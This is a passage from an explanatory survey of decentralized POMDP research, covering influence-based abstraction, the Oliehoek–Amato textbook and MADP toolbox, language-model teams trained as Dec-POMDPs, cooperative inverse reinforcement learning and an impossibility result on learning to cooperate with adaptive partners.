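The experiments used the firefighting problem and Aloha, in which neighbouring islands send radio messages that collide if they transmit at the same time. They compared the method's results with the optimal values where an exact solver could find them. In firefighting, the method matched the optimal value for two agents up to six steps and three agents up to four steps when it solved the source problem with QBG, and it came close with QMDP. It also matched every known optimum in Aloha.

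These are fairly easy tests. The two-agent firefighting problem is identical to the source problem, so only the three-agent results test the transfer. In Aloha, assigning each island one fixed action was optimal for three islands and nearly optimal for four.

Oliehoek and colleagues compared the method with other approximate planners on larger teams. In five-step firefighting with up to ten agents, its plans were at least as good as those of an ordinary forward sweep and a cross-entropy search, except with four agents. The cross-entropy search ran out of memory beyond five agents. Obtaining the payoffs by fitting a sum of local terms to the full QMDP solution gave slightly better plans for five and six agents but very bad ones for four, and it requires solving the full problem first.

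The largest firefighting teams for which the method computed a plan were as follows.

| Horizon | Agents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 750 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 |

Earlier methods for general factored Dec-POMDPs had reached about 20 agents. Running time grew linearly with the size of the team, and memory was the limiting factor. The number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon, so the largest feasible team shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens.

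At these sizes, the only baseline available was a team acting at random. Oliehoek and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the plans are nearly optimal. The expected total score for six steps was about the same as for five, so almost no fires remained by the last step, and the optimal plans for small teams show the same pattern. But a plan could put out every fire by then and still lose more points than necessary in the earlier steps.

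Oliehoek, Matthijs Spaan and Stefan Witwicki later addressed this gap in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015). They divide a large problem into small parts and assume that the rest of the system affects each part in the most favourable way possible. Adding up the best values of the parts gives an upper bound on what the whole team can achieve, so a plan whose value is close to the bound must be close to optimal. They showed in this way that a heuristic plan for hundreds of agents was near-optimal. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the bound is not guaranteed to be tight on a given problem.

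### Influence-based abstraction

That bound replaces the outside world with a best case. A more precise approach predicts how the outside world will affect one agent's part of the problem. Raphen Becker and colleagues, and later Witwicki and Edmund Durfee, had developed this idea for restricted classes of problems. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, extended it to general factored problems and proved that it can be exact. The method takes the other agents' policies as given and finds one agent's best response, the policy that performs best given theirs.

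The direct way to compute a best response is to treat the teammates as part of the environment. The result is a POMDP, but its hidden state includes every variable in the problem and every teammate's history. Influence-based abstraction keeps only a local model, which must include all the variables that directly affect the agent's own observations and rewards. Outside variables and actions matter only where they affect the local model directly, and Oliehoek and colleagues call these entry points influence sources. If u stands for the sources, x for the local state, a for the agent's action and D for the relevant part of the local history, then

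Pr(x′ | x, a, D) = Σᵤ Pr(x′ | x, a, u) · I(u | D)

The influence I(u | D) is the probability of each value of the sources given D. The planner can discard the rest of the problem once it has computed the influence for every time step.

In one of their examples, two robots search a house for an object such as a remote control. The second robot's local model contains its own location, the object's location and whether either robot has found the object. The first robot's location is outside the model, but it affects whether the object gets found, so it is an influence source.

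The prediction has to depend on history because local events give information about the rest of the system. Suppose the first robot goes to the kitchen or the bedroom with equal probability and stays there, while the second robot is elsewhere. A robot in the same room as the object finds it with probability 0.8 per step. If the object is in the kitchen and nobody has found it after one step, the probability that the first robot is in the kitchen falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth. The probability that it finds the object at the next step is then about 0.13, compared with 0.4 if the history is ignored.

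D must contain enough of the local history that adding more would not improve the prediction. In the worst case it needs the entire history, but often much less is enough. In another example, a Mars rover can navigate better once a satellite has sent it a route. The rover's model only needs to store whether the route has arrived and, if so, when.

Oliehoek and colleagues proved that the best response in the local model has the same value as one computed from the full problem. Calculating the influence is a hard inference problem in general, but the method saves work when the influence has a compact form or when the agent must plan repeatedly against the same influence. A best response may not be part of the best joint policy, since the teammates' policies may be poor. To find a good joint policy, a planner can search over the influences that agents exert on one another. Many policies can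 have the same influence, so there may be far fewer influences than policies to search.

### Learning the influence

A neural network can learn to predict the influence from simulated data, with some error. A standard calculation bounds the resulting loss in reward. Suppose that at every step, for every local history, the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most ε, and that each reward lies between −R and R. An error with k steps left changes the expected future reward by at most εkR. Over h steps, the value of any fixed policy changes by at most εRh(h − 1)/2. The policy that looks best in the approximate model therefore loses at most twice that, εRh(h − 1), compared with the true best response. With R = 1, ten steps and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9.

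Elena Congeduti, Alexander Mey and Oliehoek derived guarantees of this kind in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2021). They showed that cross-entropy, the usual objective for training networks that predict probabilities, is suitable here because a low enough value implies a small error in the predicted influence. Because training controls the average error and a worst-case bound must also cover rare histories, they also proposed ways to estimate the error from samples. These estimates correlated well with the actual loss in their experiments.

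Miguel Suau, Oliehoek and colleagues used learned influence to speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Their 2022 paper at the machine learning conference ICML combined a simulator of one small region with a neural network that generates the influence of everything outside it. Agents learned to control the traffic lights at one intersection in a larger road network and to collect items in a warehouse shared with other robots. Training was considerably faster because the agent did not have to wait for a simulation of the whole system.

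A second paper that year, at NeurIPS, gave every agent its own local simulator and ran the simulators in parallel. The influence predictors become outdated as the other agents learn, so the method periodically retrains them on data from the full system. The method could train large teams in a few hours. It also reduced a common problem in multi-agent learning, where each agent has to adapt to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

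*Influence Learning in Complex Systems* (2025), by Congeduti, Roberto Rocchetta and Oliehoek, examined whether influence can be learned in more realistic settings. They found that it often can, even in large systems, and that predictors trained on short runs can remain accurate over much longer ones.

### Other kinds of structure

Other researchers have solved larger problems by making different assumptions. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) covers problems in which chance affects only the starting state. After that, each joint action has exactly one outcome and produces one joint observation. This model suits some high-level robot planning, such as finding a way through a building where some doors may be locked.

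Their solver improves one agent's policy at a time while keeping the others fixed. Each improvement step requires solving a deterministic POMDP, for which fast solvers exist. The procedure aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own policy, though a different joint policy may still do better.

All their tests have two agents, so the large problems are large because of their number of states. In the largest, the agents cross a five-by-five grid where 14 connections may be blocked, which gives about 10 million states. The solver achieved an average return of 873 in 28 minutes, while the best earlier planner that completed the task achieved 531 in 69 minutes. An implementation of MAA* ran out of memory on a three-by-three version with a horizon of ten. On that smaller grid, an earlier equilibrium method achieved a return of 918 in 24 seconds,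 slightly higher than the new solver's 913, which took 2 seconds.

Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, assume instead that the team consists of a few groups of interchangeable agents. Members of a group have the same actions and observations, and swapping two of them makes no difference to the rewards or probabilities. The planner then only needs to decide how many agents in each group follow each policy. For a single group of N agents with p possible individual policies, the number of options falls from pᴺ to

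(N + p − 1)! / (N! · (p − 1)!)

which is polynomial in N when p stays the same. They prove that planning time is also polynomial in the number of agents if the number of groups, the actions, the observations and the horizon are all fixed, and that the resulting plan is still optimal.

The paper contains proofs and a worked Dec-Tiger example, but no timed experiments. With two agents and two steps, each agent has 27 policies, and counting reduces 729 joint policies to 378. With 100 interchangeable agents that have 27 policies each, counting would reduce about 10¹⁴³ joint policies to about 6 × 10²⁶, still far too many to list. The number of individual policies p also remains doubly exponential in the horizon, and Karabulut and Braun acknowledge that counting helps only when there are many agents relative to the number of policies. It would not help with the row of firefighters, because each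 of them can reach a different pair of houses.

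## The textbook, the toolbox and cooperative AI, from 2015

By the mid-2010s, research on Dec-POMDPs was spread across conference papers, theses and survey chapters. Oliehoek and Christopher Amato brought much of it together in their 2016 textbook. It covers exact and approximate planning for finite horizons, as well as planning for infinite horizons. In the infinite-horizon case, each policy is a controller with a fixed number of memory states instead of a tree that grows with the horizon. Another chapter covers factored models, actions that last several time steps, communication and learning.

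Oliehoek and Amato wrote the book for graduate students and researchers in artificial intelligence, operations research and control theory. They expect readers to know standard search algorithms, probability and some game theory. In the preface they admit a bias towards examples and methods from their own work, and note that the topics they chose as promising overlap heavily with their recent papers.

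### Environment and agents

The book also fills a gap in the usual definition of a Dec-POMDP, which leaves out what the agents can tell each other. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the nine components of the model are the same whether the agents never communicate or instantly share every sound they hear, but the best three-step plan is worth 5.19 in the first case and 13.02 in the second.

Oliehoek and Amato therefore split a multi-agent problem into an environment and an agent component, which makes the difference between the two Dec-Tiger teams visible. The environment contains the states, actions, observations, probabilities and rewards. The agent component describes what messages each agent receives, what internal states it can be in, how it updates them and how it chooses an action. Whoever poses the problem specifies the environment, the criterion to optimize and some parts of the agents,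 and the planner fills in the rest.

| Part of each agent | Dec-POMDP | Multi-agent POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | None | All teammates' observations, instantly |
| Internal states | Planner chooses | Joint beliefs |
| Update rule | Planner chooses | Bayes' rule |
| Policy | Planner chooses | Planner chooses |

Many cases lie in between. If messages take k steps to arrive, for example, all agents know the joint belief from k steps ago and are uncertain only about what their teammates have observed since. Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a model in which agents choose messages from an alphabet and each message reduces the team's reward. The messages have no preset meaning. The planner might assign "A" to hearing the tiger on the left, if that leads to the highest reward. Such a problem can still be rewritten as an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so methods for the basic model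 also apply.

### The MADP toolbox

Oliehoek and his collaborators spent many years developing a software library based on the same view of multi-agent problems. *The MADP Toolbox* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a collection of ready-made solvers and a basis for writing new ones. MADP stands for multiagent decision process. The library is written in C++ and covers MDPs, POMDPs, Dec-POMDPs, factored versions of these and games in which each agent has its own reward.

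The toolbox includes GMAA*-ICE, its fastest optimal solver for Dec-POMDPs, and a cross-entropy search, its most scalable approximate solver. Users can describe a problem in a plain text .dpomdp file, a format that extends an older one for single-agent POMDPs. Oliehoek and colleagues compared the toolbox with seven other packages, none of which supported problems with both several agents and partial observability.

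The toolbox is free software under the GNU General Public License, version 3. The 2017 paper describes version 0.4.1, which follows the C++98 standard. The code is available in the *MADP* repository on GitHub, where the developers invite bug reports and patches but give no schedule for new releases.

### From planning to learning

Every planner described so far needs the full model, including all its probabilities. In practice these may be unknown, and the agents then have to learn by trial and error. The 2016 book gives this subject only a few pages, because little research existed on learning in teams with partial observability. Besides the problem of teammates whose behaviour keeps changing, Oliehoek and Amato point out that it is unclear when and how the agents should see the reward.

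In *Interactive Learning and Decision Making*, Oliehoek (2018) describes a learning problem as a Dec-POMDP with some unknown components. He considers this a minimal assumption because it means only that some hidden state could explain what the agents observe. A learning algorithm need not try to reconstruct that state.

Many learning methods use centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use information from all the agents, but each finished policy depends only on one agent's own history. This resembles the planning set-up, in which one computer plans for the whole team. Some planning ideas also carried over to learning. Planners use sums of local values for large teams, and Oliehoek points to deep-learning variants of these sums, including QMIX, from 2018.

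### Teams of language models

Amato's group has since applied the definition to large language models. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 book and represents a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is a complete response, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns. All agents receive the same reward for their combined output. A preprint of the paper appeared in August 2025. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls the paper the earliest systematic treatment of its kind among the works the survey covers.

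The exact planners are useless here because an agent with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions, compared with three in Dec-Tiger. The problem definition still applies, but the solution method comes from reinforcement learning. The algorithm generates several joint responses to the same task, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and makes the agents more likely to produce the responses that scored above average.

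In one experiment, two small models each summarized the same Reddit post without communicating, one briefly and one in detail. After training, the pair reached a normalized score of 94.5%. A single untrained model scored 36.7%, and untrained pairs scored between 21.7% and 23.2%, even when they could read each other's drafts. The score rewards suitable lengths, overlapping vocabulary and transition words, and does not measure accuracy. Most of the trained pair's advantage came from the lengths. The experiment shows that two models can learn to meet a joint format without communicating, but gives little evidence about whether they write better summaries.

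Longer conversations make this way of training expensive. If the algorithm samples K joint responses at every turn, the possible conversations branch like a tree, and n agents must produce

nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1)

responses for a conversation of H turns. For two agents, four samples and four turns, that is 680 responses, compared with eight for a single conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, instead train a second network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. A critic that sees all the agents' histories worked best on coding tasks with rare rewards and on long tasks in the game Minecraft. Separate critics that each see one agent's history failed to converge on those tasks.

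*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds something like a belief. A small network summarizes what an agent has seen and been told. During training, the network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions, using the full record of each episode. After training, it uses only the agent's own information. The table gives average percentage scores on the paper's six tasks.

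| Task | Test cases | One trained agent | Trained pair | Trained pair with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Web search across languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Web search across sources | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
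| Editing a file system | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The pair with beliefs did best on every task, though the test sets are small and its lead over a single agent in the cross-language search is well within the variation between runs. Without beliefs, a pair did worse than one agent on two tasks. In the file system, one partner can only read and the other can only write, so they have to take turns, while a single agent can do both.

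The belief network also learns only about the partner it trains with. As in planning, a belief about a teammate depends on an assumption about that teammate's policy, and these experiments do not test the network with a new partner.

Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) also use a Dec-POMDP in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*. The joint reward accounts for quality, speed and coordination cost in writing and coding.

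### A robot that learns a person's goal

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. The Dec-POMDP is useful here because it separates failures of coordination from conflicts of interest. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the two agents share a reward, so they open different doors only because they have received different observations.

The Dec-POMDP's closest link to research on aligning AI with human goals is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this setting, a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Dec-POMDP terms, the person's goal is a part of the state that the robot cannot see. The paper cites the complexity result from 2000 by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman. *Open Problems in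 Cooperative AI* (2020), an agenda for the field, cites the 2016 paper.

According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is helping a person, it can be suboptimal for the person to act as they would alone. Suppose, for example, that a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a robot will fetch one of them. Fetching the right one is worth 10 points. Working alone, the person would boil water first in either case, which is worth 1 point. This doesn't show which drink they want, so the robot chooses correctly half the time and the expected total is 6. If the person instead takes out the teapot first when they want tea, which is worth 0.8 points, and still boils water first when they want coffee, the robot can always fetch the right drink, and the expected total rises to 10.9.

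Finding the best pair of policies reduces to a POMDP with a single planner, much as a Dec-POMDP does. The difficulty is also similar, because the planner must choose a complete rule for the person, with one action for each possible goal. With five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. In its solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching.

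### Partners with other aims or unknown plans

The Dec-POMDP assumes that all agents share a goal and that someone has planned their policies together. These assumptions limit how far it applies to cooperation in general, since companies' agents may have competing interests and a robot may have to work with a person it has never met.

Partially observable stochastic games drop the shared reward but keep the rest of the model, so a planner can still compute the probabilities of histories and joint beliefs. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, but Oliehoek and Amato note that there is no clear way to identify the best equilibrium. In slides for their work on critics, Liu and colleagues list the lack of a guaranteed optimum as a drawback of training language models this way.

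Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. If two people need to meet at either of two equally good places, there are two perfect joint plans, and each person may follow a different one. Some researchers train agents with many artificial partners or with models learned from human behaviour. Others have an agent plan for itself and treat how its partner makes decisions as part of the hidden state, as in the interactive POMDP that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed in 2005. The interactive POMDP requires a prior over the partner's possible strategies, which is hard to specify if the partner is also learning and has beliefs about the agent.

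### A limit on learning to cooperate

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether an agent could do without such assumptions. In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same simple game forever. Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and sees all of Bob's past actions, but she does not know his strategy, which may adapt to what she does. Alice's regret is the average payoff she would have got by playing the best fixed action from the start, minus the average payoff she actually gets.

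Some partners make success trivially impossible. If Bob punishes one wrong move forever, Alice cannot find out what he wants without ruining her chances. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude such partners by requiring Bob to be open-ended, which means that if Alice commits to an action forever, her long-run average payoff must be the same whatever happened before. Bob always forgives early mistakes, but he may take a long time.

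The guarantees of earlier algorithms also assumed a limit on how long Bob could take to adapt, so that Alice could try each action for a while and trust the result. Even a simple learner may break this assumption, such as one that chooses the best response to how often Alice has taken each action. If she has gone left 1,000 times, Bob will not follow her to the right until she has gone right more than 1,000 times. The time Alice needs to test a new action fairly therefore grows with the length of play.

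The proof uses a game with N actions in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended Bob who defeats it.

If Alice's algorithm always eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. She has probably settled on a different one, so she keeps earning about 1/N when she could have earned 1.

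If her algorithm never stops exploring, Bob calculates how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and would match her afterwards, but she has usually switched by then. She again earns about 1/N, although sticking with any action would have earned her 1 in the long run.

An algorithm might also settle in some runs and explore forever in others. Bob then uses whichever trick works better given the probability of each. For N of at least 3, this gives

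regret ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as one likes. The guaranteed regret is close to 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

This is a worst-case result. Bob is a strange partner who knows Alice's algorithm in detail and uses that knowledge in a way that also hurts the team. For algorithms that mix settling and exploring, his strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a guarantee is possible if partners are limited to computable strategies. The theorem shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about how the partner adapts beyond a willingness to forgive. It does not show that machines cannot learn to cooperate with people.

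Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally. For example, Bob might use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to do better than a simple one, or he might reason only a limited number of steps about what Alice thinks. They left it to future work to find algorithms with guarantees under these assumptions.

### Oliehoek's own views

In his 2018 overview, Oliehoek says his research aims to build teams of agents that coordinate and learn in complex environments inhabited by others, including humans. He defines interaction as a two-way flow of influence. Agents are uncertain about the effects of their actions, the state and what other agents will do, and he argues that ignoring these uncertainties can lead to arbitrarily poor behaviour.

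He also answers researchers who avoid POMDPs because they are intractable. In his view, deciding under uncertainty is itself hard, and choosing a different model does not change that. He thinks researchers should look for special cases, approximations and heuristics. Ignoring the uncertainty may bring faster progress at first but could limit it in the long run.

He called learning models of other agents' behaviour, especially human behaviour, one of the grand challenges. He expected progress to require benchmark tasks and models that researchers can share, as they share pre-trained networks for recognizing images. Four years later, he and Loftin wrote that they hoped their impossibility result would lead to algorithms that reliably learn to cooperate with humans. The publication list on his website includes a 2025 paper on SHARPIE, a software framework for experiments on reinforcement learning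 and human-AI interaction.

Oliehoek has also co-authored papers on alignment, including *MORAL* (2022), on aligning AI with human norms, and a 2024 paper on explaining the reward functions that AI systems learn. This work is separate from his research on Dec-POMDPs. Neither the 2016 book nor the 2018 overview presents Dec-POMDP planning as AI safety research.
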